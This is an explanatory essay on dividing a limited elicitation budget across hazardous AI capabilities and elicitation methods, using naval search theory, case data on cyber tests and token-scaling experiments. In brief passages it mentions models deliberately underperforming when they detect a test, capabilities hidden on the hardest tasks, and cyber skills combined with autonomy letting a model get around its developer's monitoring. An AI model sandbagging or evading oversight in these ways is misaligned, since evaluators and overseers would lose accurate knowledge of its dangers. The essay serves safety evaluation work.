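# Dividing a limited elicitation budget across hazardous capabilities and elicitation methods

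## The problem of dividing elicitation effort, and the search theory it borrows

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, often before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, says the capabilities to test for include cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy that raises the risk of losing control. It also says that current tests cannot yet rule out any given one of these capabilities. One model gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and nobody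 noticed until after the model's release.

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to perform as well as it can, since just typing in a question is a poor way to find out what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that push the model to plan, access to a command line or the internet, many attempts with the best one kept, several copies of the model criticizing each other, and an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model step by step through a long task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, is another technique. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

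*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory bug) in a cybersecurity benchmark. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, without retraining it. The model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

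### What a failed test means

When a model completes a hazardous task, evaluators learn that it can do at least that much, and perhaps a good deal more. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound. A failed test is harder to interpret because the model may lack the capability, or the evaluators may have failed to find it. The transcript may look much the same in either case.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, offers a partial way of telling the two apart in its elicitation guidelines. Some failures are "spurious", such as when the agent's code cuts off half the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds and a little fine-tuning would remove the refusal. Others are "real", such as when the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept and there is no obvious fix. METR presents this sorting as informed guesswork and had not tested the categories experimentally.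 Still, it suggests that an evaluator needs a view about the *cause of hiding*, the reason a capability does not show in default testing. Causes include refusal, missing tools, runs that stop too early, and deliberate underperformance by a model that recognizes the test.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that finite black-box testing cannot in general certify a claim about a model's behaviour on every input, because all of the model's errors may fall in a small set of inputs that no test covers. Ordinary sampling can still certify average performance on a known distribution. The theorem concerns errors, but a hazardous skill that appears only under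 a rare prompt is hard to rule out for the same reason.

A failure to elicit a capability is more reassuring the harder the evaluators looked. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some capability, and that their effort would find it 60% of the time if it were there. In 100 such cases, 30 models would have the capability, and the tests would find it in 18 and miss it in 12. The tests would also find nothing in the 70 models without it. So of the 82 models where the tests found nothing, 12 would still have the capability, which is about 15%, or half the evaluator's original estimate. If the effort were so thin that it would find the capability only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 28%.

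### What there is to divide

Elicitation takes several kinds of effort. Expert hours come from red-teamers, who attack the model as a misuser would, and from specialists in biology or network security, who write the prompts and judge whether an answer would work. Fine-tuning takes computing power and time to assemble the training examples, and scaffolds take engineering work. Longer runs cost more money because an agent that works on a task for two days uses far more computation than one that stops after ten minutes, and evaluators usually want several attempts. To compare these kinds of effort, an evaluator has to convert them into one *effort unit*, and a convenient size is 100 expert hours or the same amount in money.

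*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties the size of the total elicitation budget to the goal of matching what a motivated bad actor could achieve with comparable fine-tuning, prompting and computation. Further improvement is always possible, so there is no natural stopping point, and the paper leaves the right amount of elicitation as an open question. Developers' own policies take a similar approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to scale elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model, but marks it down for not specifying those resources or how much computing power goes into fine-tuning.

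A benchmark of this kind can at best set the total elicitation budget. A team with six weeks and four biologists still has to decide how to divide its time between pathogens and malware, and whether to spend the next month's money on a better scaffold or a fine-tuning run.

The total budget is often too small anyway. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, observe that leading labs typically gave outside evaluators limited time with new systems, and that METR's resources for testing OpenAI's o1 before release were well below the level described as conservative in its own example protocol. Their evidence is from 2024, but the pressure behind these limits, a race to release first, largely remains.

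With a short budget, the obvious default is *uniform coverage*, which gives every hazard the same effort. It is easy to defend, but it gives as much effort to a capability the model almost certainly lacks as to one it may well have, and as much to a hazard that would surface in an afternoon as to one that takes months to expose. People who search the sea for a living faced the same problem eighty years ago.

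### A lost object at sea

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. French investigators determined that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the last known position, a large area of ocean floor at a depth of 14,000 feet. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they mapped the area after two years of failed searches.

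Their approach divides the search area into *cells* and gives each one a *prior probability*, the searcher's estimate, before looking, of how likely the object is to be there. For Flight 447, the prior combined three accounts of the crash: one that treated every point in the circle as equally likely, one based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at altitude, and one that traced the drift of recovered bodies backward in time. Because sensors are imperfect, each cell also has a *detection function*, which gives the probability of finding the object with a given amount of effort, usually measured in hours at sea, if it is there.

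In symbols, the object lies in one of J cells. Cell j has prior p(j), and b_j(z) is the probability that z hours of search in that cell will find an object that is there. A plan that spends z_1 hours in the first cell, z_2 in the second and so on succeeds with probability

P = p(1) b_1(z_1) + p(2) b_2(z_2) + … + p(J) b_J(z_J)

and the task is to make P as large as possible with no more than T hours in all. (The solution, roughly, is to shift hours around until one more hour would gain the same amount in every cell that gets any.)

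The Flight 447 search also shows that a failed search can mean either that the target is elsewhere or that the detection method didn't work. For 31 days in the summer of 2009, two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues put the chance of hearing at least one beacon near a ship's track at 77%, allowing for crash damage. The silence therefore cut the probability of the cells along the tracks, relative to cells the ships had not covered, to less than a quarter of what it had been. The wreck was in one of the areas the ships had covered. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a full battery, and it still made no sound. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, writes that with working beacons the listening search would very likely have succeeded and nobody would have needed the later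 analysis.

The analysts doubted at the time that the beacons were working, and drew a second map on the assumption that both were dead. The wreck turned out to lie in a high-probability part of that map. In retrospect, they would have preferred a single joint distribution over where the wreck was and whether the beacons worked. When a model refuses every prompt, its failure to show a capability is as uninformative as silence from a dead beacon. The evaluator likewise needs to estimate jointly whether the capability is present and what might be suppressing it.

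### Where the theory came from

Search theory began in 1942 in a US Navy research group working against German submarines in the Atlantic. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001) credits the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who joined the group in 1943, with the theory's probabilistic foundation and the first results on how best to allocate effort. His report *Search and Screening* followed in 1946. According to Samuelson's *Optimal search for moving targets*, Lawrence Stone, then a new PhD, spent seven weeks at sea advising the search for the nuclear submarine *Scorpion*, which the Navy lost in 1968. The team found the wreck that October, within 200 yards of the most likely cell on a map by his colleague Tony Richardson. Stone's 1975 book, *Theory of Optimal Search*, won the Lanchester Prize for operations research. The US Coast Guard had planned rescues with a simplified manual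 version of the theory since about 1957; *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost) dates its first computerized system to 1974 and the start of work on a successor to 2003. Some evidence that such planning helps comes from Navy patrol aircraft that hunted submarines with a computer planner alongside the old manual method. Stone told Samuelson that the computer-planned searches had about twice the probability of detection.

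### From the seabed to the model

| Search at sea | Elicitation |
|---|---|
| Lost object | A hazardous capability the model may have |
| Cell of the map | One hazardous capability at one level of severity |
| Prior probability for a cell | The evaluator's probability, before the search, that the model has that capability |
| Sensor | A method: prompting, agent tools, longer runs, fine-tuning |
| Detection function | Probability of finding a capability that is present, for a given effort |
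| Hours of ship time | Effort units, up to the release deadline |
| Dead beacon | A cause of hiding, such as refusal |

Search theory only partly fits elicitation. A wreck lies in exactly one cell, so the probabilities on a sea map sum to one. They need not do so in elicitation, because a model may have several hazardous capabilities or none. Some capabilities also matter far more than others, so the evaluator needs a *harm weight* for each cell, which a search for a single wreck doesn't need.

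A wreck also neither chooses a strategy nor reacts to the searcher, which makes looking for it what Frost and Stone call a one-sided search. Most elicitation is one-sided too. But a model that underperforms on purpose when it detects a test is more like a submarine that knows it is being hunted, and the one-sided theory does not cover it.

The detection function is also harder to estimate for elicitation than for search and rescue. The Coast Guard has tables of how likely an aircraft is to spot a four-man raft at a given range, altitude and sea state. Evaluators have no comparable tables for, say, the chance of finding a bioweapons capability with 200 hours of prompting, so they have to estimate it from whatever budget curves researchers have measured.

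### What is proved, what is measured, and what is neither

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2026) restates the central theorems on dividing effort from Stone's book. If effort in each cell brings steady or diminishing returns, a *uniformly optimal plan* exists. Such a plan is best at every moment of the search, not only at the end, and it usually spreads effort unevenly across cells. But the plan maximizes the searcher's own probability of success, computed from the searcher's own map of where the object might be. Hong gives examples in which a different plan does better against the object's actual position. Koopman disliked subjective probabilities for a similar reason, and Stone replied, in Samuelson's profile, that the theory is hard to apply without them. Evaluators need them too, since nobody has a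 long record of similar models for estimating how often each capability turns up.

Figures such as Naptime's jump from 5% to 71% are measurements on particular AI models and tasks, so applying one to a new model is a judgement call.

The link between search theory and elicitation is an assumption. Nobody has proved that a hazardous capability behaves like an object in a cell, or that the usual exponential detection function describes a red team's progress. There also seems to be no experiment comparing a division of expert hours computed this way with an even spread. The theorems guarantee the arithmetic once the inputs are chosen, but not the quality of those inputs.

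As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply Stone's or Koopman's theory directly to elicitation, though several papers come close. Bova and colleagues order tests by the severity of the danger they can detect and give each level a test sensitivity, meaning a rate of detection. The probability of missing everything above a given level then falls exponentially with the sensitivity accumulated there. Koopman used the same form for a random search at sea, but Bova and colleagues reach it through survival analysis. In one of their simulations, with fairly weak testing throughout, the chance of never noticing that a model had crossed a danger threshold rose from just under 10% to 40% when testing nearly stopped slightly above the threshold. They sensibly advise balancing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for worse dangers, but they give no formula for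 the split.

The closest experimental work divides effort among prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models, then ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer by how likely they seemed to produce one under heavier sampling. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had passed the first round failed when sampled 150 times. Testing only the top-ranked tenth would have caught 25.4% of those hidden failures, against 10% for a random tenth; for the other model the figure was 18.7%. So uneven effort can beat even effort when there is some signal about where to look. But each cell in this study is a single prompt, and the only effort is repeated sampling, which takes few resources. The study doesn't address choices between different kinds of effort,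 such as a biologist's time and a fine-tuning run. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* also moves samples away from test items whose scores are already settled, but it aims to measure precisely rather than to find something hidden.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also uses this mathematics, for an AI agent searching company records for a requirement that may not be there. Each pass may miss the requirement even if it is there, and each failed pass lowers the odds that the next will succeed. An evaluator trying to elicit a hazardous capability faces almost the same problem. However, the paper assumes that the agent already knows or has estimated both the probability that the requirement exists and the chance of finding it on each pass, and it leaves the case where these are unknown to future research.

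## Choosing the cells, the probabilities and the objective

An evaluator has to define the cells in words, and many official categories are too broad to use. For instance, the "cyber offense" category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any large, sophisticated attack that a model might make easier. A team could search that category for a year and still disagree about whether it had found the capability. A usable cell needs a named capability, a severity threshold, and a description, written before the search, of the evidence that would count as finding it.

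### From "cyber" to something searchable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gets much closer. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws nobody knew about) in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. A model can meet either threshold in two ways, by finding and exploiting flaws or by running an entire attack. These skills take different tests, so an evaluator would do better with four cells here than with two.

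As evidence, OpenAI uses automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these tests for one model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in doing so. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it gained full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

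The perfect benchmark score did not settle the matter. *The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) separates detecting an object from recognizing it. The International Ice Patrol's radar detects both ships and icebergs, and operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed. Similarly, the high score on known flaws was a sign of a possible capability, and the expert tests identified it. Someone still had to judge that a browser and an operating system could represent "many" systems. It is better to make that judgement before the search, when nobody yet has a stake in the answer.

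The threshold should also specify who is using the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer whose cyber threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field. A table in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes a threshold that a model can meet by helping either a low-skilled attacker or a well-resourced expert. Testing how a model helps novices requires novice participants, while testing its ability to hack on its own requires only the model and a target. These tests are separate cells with separate costs, even though a summary would list both under "cyber".

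### Too coarse, too fine, overlapping

A coarse cell can look well searched when most of it is untouched. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) found that cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and staying inside a network after breaking in. If a team spends 300 hours on exploits, finds nothing and lowers its probability for "cyber", it does so having learned almost nothing about the rest of the cell. OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication, partly because self-improvement needs different tests from the other two.

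Cells can also be too fine. Each cell needs its own probability, weight and detection function, and nobody can estimate those for 500 cells. Rodriguez and colleagues offer a sensible way to decide when to stop dividing. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, reduced them to seven typical patterns of attack, and looked within each for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time or skill from attackers. A model that helps with a stage that is already quick and easy changes little, so that stage probably doesn't need a cell.

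If two cells overlap, the same success counts twice and too much effort goes to the overlap. Bova and colleagues treat the region where two tests overlap as a composite test with its own level of danger, and an evaluator can likewise give the shared skill its own cell. Severity levels nearly always overlap, since a model that can break into hardened systems can presumably break into ordinary ones. One fix is to weight the higher level only for the extra harm. If High has a weight of 1 and the full harm at Critical is 5, the Critical cell gets a weight of 4, and a Critical find also counts as a High find, for a total of 5.

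### Where the probabilities come from

The previous model is the natural starting point for setting the probabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, for cyber. In August 2026, after a few days of evaluations on Astra and some expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical. That was enough to justify tighter security, but not to set a prior probability, because "cannot rule out" could mean 5% or 60%, and those would lead to very different budgets.

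Trends help in adjusting the probabilities. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, and the following February it deployed the first model that it treated as High. The trend was a good guide in that case, but Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely heavily on past trends will be late to notice when progress speeds up. Past estimates of danger also tend to be too low, because they include only what earlier tests found, and the errors build up from one model to the next.

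A model's results on one task are informative about related tasks because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models and found that treating benchmarks as independent understates how closely they are related. They also found that test items overlap, so ten correct answers may provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

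It is less clear how far to trust this correlation for a hazardous capability, because these are ordinary benchmarks and part of the correlation comes from comparing weak old models with strong new ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the general factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived, though the last group had only four models. Hardy and colleagues found that gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another. A strong coding score should raise the probability for exploit development quite a lot, and the probability for growing a pathogen rather less.

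Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps and turn the evidence into a number. Rodriguez and colleagues asked experts how costly each stage of some historical attacks had been. This is easier to answer than "how likely is it that the model can do this?", but someone still has to convert the cost into a probability. A reasonable routine is to start with how far the last model fell short, adjust for the trend and for related tasks, and have several experts write down a figure before they talk to each other. The result will still be rough, and Hong showed that a plan that is optimal for a bad prior can do worse than a cruder plan.

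### What a find is worth

The harm weight is the value of finding a capability that is present. It corresponds to the reward in *Optimal Search and Stop*, a search theory paper in which the searcher's reward depends on which box the target is found in. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the best plan unchanged.

Developers already use weights informally. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results to represent the whole category. But the value of finding a capability also depends on what people would do differently as a result. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in biology triggers safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical rating halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the developer is already applying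 the High safeguards to a model, confirming again that it is High prevents very little harm. The High biology cell should therefore get a small weight, and the effort should go to testing whether the model is Critical.

The weight w should leave out the likelihood that AI can help, because p already covers it. An evaluator who lowers both w and p because biology seems "unlikely" discounts it twice. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their attack patterns by how common they were, how severe they were, and how likely AI was to help. That works for picking a shortlist, but in a calculation the first two belong in w and the third belongs mostly in p.

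### One ship, several capabilities

Failing to elicit a hazardous capability in one cell need not raise the probabilities of the other cells, and can even lower them. This differs from searching for a ship, which must be somewhere, so a failed search of one cell raises the probability of all the others.

Suppose two cells each have a 50% chance of containing a target, and a search of the first finds nothing. The search would have succeeded 80% of the time if a target were there. If the target is a single ship in one of the two cells, the probability for the second cell rises to 83%. If the cells hold two unrelated capabilities, the probability for the second stays at 50%. The capabilities might instead depend on a shared general ability, so that there is a 40% chance that the model has both, a 40% chance that it has neither, and a 10% chance of each one alone. In that case, the failed search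 lowers the probability for the second cell to 30%.

An evaluator who finds nothing in cyber does not automatically have a reason to search harder in biology, and may have a reason to search less. The exception is when the same cause, such as refusal, hides capabilities in both cells. The failure in cyber is then weak evidence about the model's general ability, and refusal or another shared cause may also be limiting what the evaluator finds in biology.

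Search theorists have studied multiple targets, but their models fit elicitation only loosely. In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017), a searcher opens boxes until they have found all of a fixed number of balls, whereas an evaluator doesn't know how many hazardous capabilities an AI has. *Sequential Search for an Unknown Number of Objects of Nonuniform Size* (1972) allows for an unknown number but assumes that bigger objects are easier to find, and a bigger AI hazard may well be harder to find.

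### What to maximize

The aim is obvious with one ship, but with several possible capabilities there are at least three reasonable aims, which can lead to very different plans.

An evaluator could maximize the expected harm-weighted detections. If z_j is the effort in cell j and d_j its detection function, this is

V = w_1 p_1 d_1(z_1) + w_2 p_2 d_2(z_2) + … + w_J p_J d_J(z_J)

Another aim is to maximize the chance of at least one detection. If the cells are independent, this chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_j d_j) over all cells. Or the evaluator could minimize the worst miss, which is the largest value of w_j p_j (1 − d_j) in any cell.

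This invented example divides 500 expert hours between cyber and biology. The prior probability that a dangerous capability is present is 60% for cyber, which has a weight of 1, and 20% for biology, which has a weight of 5. If the capability is present, the first 100 hours spent looking for it would find it 39% of the time in cyber and 18% of the time in biology. Returns diminish after that, following exponential detection functions with rates of 0.5 for cyber and 0.2 for biology per 100 hours.

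| Hours on cyber / biology | Harm-weighted detections | Chance of at least one | Worst miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 0 | 0.55 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 200 / 300 | 0.83 | 44% | 0.55 |
| 100 / 400 | 0.79 | 32% | 0.45 |

Each row is the best split, in blocks of 100 hours, for one of the three aims. The split that maximizes the chance of finding something gives no hours to biology. This would make sense if any finding led to the same decision, such as cancelling the release. But safeguards are mostly specific to the hazard, and a cyber finding isn't a reason to put biological safeguards in place.

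Minimizing the worst miss directs effort to wherever the team is weakest, but one important and nearly undetectable capability can use up the whole budget with little gain. A stricter version also ignores the priors and assumes that an opponent has hidden the target in the worst possible place. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) covers search problems of this kind. This version naturally suits a model that is hiding its abilities on purpose, but it is too pessimistic for most cells because it treats a remote possibility as a certainty.

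The harm-weighted sum is the best default. Maximizing it also minimizes the expected harm from capabilities that the search misses, because everything present is either found or missed. It is convenient as well, because for a plan fixed in advance the sum is correct whether or not the capabilities are related. (Expected values add up regardless of correlation. Correlation starts to matter once the team changes the plan in response to results.)

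The sum counts five finds of weight 1 as equal to one find of weight 5, which not everyone will accept when the large harm is a pandemic. It also leaves out the downsides of false alarms and the extra danger of combined capabilities. OpenAI notes that strong cyber skills together with long-range autonomy could let a model get around the company's own monitoring, which is worse than the two separate dangers added together. Bova and colleagues leave combined capabilities as an open problem. For now, the practical answer is to give a dangerous combination its own cell.

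### Severe tests and tests near the frontier

The sum also gives no credit for what today's tests reveal about the next model. This matters most when the cells are severity levels of a single hazard, which is the case that Bova and colleagues model. They write r(y) for the sensitivity of the tests at severity y. If the model's true level is y_t, the chance that the tests detect nothing above level y is

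exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

Tests for dangers beyond y_t fail. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, a model five levels past a danger threshold would go undetected with probability exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

In the model, evaluators may badly underestimate how dangerous an AI system is, or notice too late that it has crossed a threshold. In one simulation, they tested very little until slightly past the threshold and heavily after that. Their estimates fell far behind the real danger before any system reached the threshold, and they noticed the crossing about one time step later than they would have with steady testing. In another simulation, the threshold lay above the point where testing dropped off, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose past 80%. The numbers are illustrative because Bova and colleagues did not fit the model to real evaluations.

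Evaluators don't know exactly how dangerous the next model will be, so they can't put all their effort at that level and just below it. Bova and colleagues therefore want a balance between severe tests and tests near the frontier. Testing only near the frontier will leave a team further and further behind if danger grows faster than expected, while a team that tests only around a distant threshold won't see models approaching it and may take the lack of findings as a reason to cut the budget. The harm-weighted sum already gives part of this balance, because p is higher near the frontier and w is higher further up. An evaluator who expects to test the next model too should give the frontier cells some extra weight, since they supply the priors for that model.

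Severe tests are also expensive, so they are an obvious thing to cut. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated the effect of cutting them. It assumed that the length of task models could complete would keep doubling about every seven months until 2030, as it had been doing. The cost of running a task roughly doubled with each doubling of the time it would take a person. A full evaluation covered tasks from those the model would pass 90% of the time to those it would pass 10% of the time. When money was short, the simulated evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first. The danger threshold was a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about two weeks.

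The effect of cutting the budget depended on how the evaluators turned results into a verdict. One method fits a logistic curve of success against difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. It detected the crossing on time even after large cuts. The other method, which is closer to common practice, adds up success rates with more weight on harder tasks and compares the total with a fixed pass mark. It worked only with close to a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late, and with deep cuts it increasingly missed it altogether. This is because tasks that nobody runs add nothing to the total, whereas the fitted curve can extend from the easier tasks to the missing ones.

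The simulation favours the curve because the simulated models' success rates follow a logistic curve by construction. The extrapolation would be wrong for a real capability that appears abruptly at some level of difficulty, or that the model hides on the hardest tasks. Still, a team that may lose part of its budget should word the evidence for a cell as "succeeds half the time on two-week tasks" rather than "solves 60% of the test suite", because the meaning of the second changes if the hard tasks are removed.

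## Estimating how fast effort finds a capability

Each cell also needs a detection function. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) counts the exponential form, 1 − exp(−az), among the most frequently used in search planning. Here z is the effort and a is the *detection rate*. The function has diminishing returns, so a uniformly optimal plan exists, and the evaluator only has to estimate a for each cell. But that estimate can be badly wrong if elicitation doesn't work the way the formula assumes.

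### Koopman's random search

Koopman derived the function for a searcher who wanders at random, and *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) gives the derivation step by step. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell of area A, and the sensor detects anything inside a strip of width W along the searcher's path. A short stretch of path of length Δz sweeps an area of WΔz, so the searcher finds the target on that stretch with probability WΔz/A.

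The crucial assumption is that the path consists of many segments with random lengths and directions, all independent of each other. The next stretch then has the same chance of success however much searching came before it. If B(z) is the probability that the searcher has found the target after z miles,

B(z + Δz) = B(z) + [1 − B(z)] × WΔz/A

because either the searcher had already found it, or they had not and the next stretch succeeds. Rearranging this and letting Δz shrink to nothing gives B′(z) = (W/A)[1 − B(z)]. Since B(0) = 0, the solution is

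B(z) = 1 − exp(−Wz/A)

and the detection rate a is W/A. A wider sensor raises it and a larger cell lowers it.

If the searcher travels just far enough to cover the cell once (Wz = A), random search finds the target 63% of the time, while parallel lanes with no gaps or overlaps would find it every time. Braga treats these as the lower and upper limits, with real searches in between. Navigation errors quickly push a search toward the lower limit. The random formula already fits a patrol aircraft with typical errors of 20 miles and a sweep width of 40.

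### Repeated attempts on a model

An elicitation team makes attempts instead of sweeping an area. If each attempt has the same chance q of revealing the capability, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. This is the exponential function again, with a = −ln(1 − q) per attempt. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%. Dividing a by the cost of an attempt gives the rate per dollar. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) calls this rate "negative log failure likelihood per dollar" and shows that it stays constant however many independent samples an evaluator buys.

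Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that if the capability exists, the next hour after 300 fruitless ones is as likely to find it as the first hour was. (The evaluator should by then be less confident that it exists, but the prior probability accounts for that.) A red team that records what it has tried and never repeats itself is more like the ship sailing in parallel lanes, and should do better than the formula predicts. A team whose members all know the same three jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) will do worse. So the exponential, which is a lower limit for searches at sea, is not one for elicitation.

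There is evidence that the formula works for simple resampling. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied small models attempting 128 maths problems and frontier models attacked with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts.

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks, in which they had to find a vulnerability in real software, write an input that triggers it, and patch it. They report that agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again without guidance, which they attribute to repeated mistakes. This is weaker evidence against independence between attempts than it looks, because the tasks left after one failure are mostly hard, and independent attempts would usually fail on those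 too. But either explanation is a reason not to assume, from a success rate on easy tasks, that more attempts will solve the hard ones.

### What the token sweeps measured

The best data on how effort affects success come from experiments that vary how many tokens a model may use. Tokens are the chunks of text, typically a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several of these experiments.

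AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which the institute and the security firm Irregular ran older and newer models on their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed the earlier parts of each run so the model could keep going. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

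On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain in score costs more than the last. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds five points, going from 25 to 50 million also adds five, at 25 times the price. Single runs were still cheap, averaging about $10 and never costing more than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps cost under $1 on easier challenges and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. The total cost grows because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

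*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the sweep beyond cyber, testing six frontier models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. The paper also included AISI's existing data on 71 short hacking tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

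AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the budget was capped at 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This is a reason to expect biology cells to behave differently from cyber cells, since a model can't quickly test a laboratory protocol. However, none of these benchmarks measures biological weapons skills, and HealthBench is a poor substitute.

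The number of tokens a task needs also grows with the time it would take a skilled person. AISI compared the two across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, using the cheapest successful run for each. The required tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, but an evaluator can start by estimating how long the hazardous task would take a specialist. Runs that stop well short of the corresponding budget are weak evidence about whether the model has the capability.

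### One long run or several short ones

A team with 10 million tokens can spend them *serially*, on one run in which the agent explores and corrects its mistakes, or in *parallel*, on ten fresh attempts of 1 million tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their runs. The table below shows the average gain from extending runs past the usual published budget, and the gain from splitting the full budget into ten attempts and counting a success if any attempt worked.

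| Benchmark | Longer runs, past the usual budget | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +0.3 | +28.3 |

(The small software gains don't conflict with AISI's 25%, because the usual budgets for those benchmarks already run to 7 or 16 million tokens. The two HealthBench figures use different scoring.)

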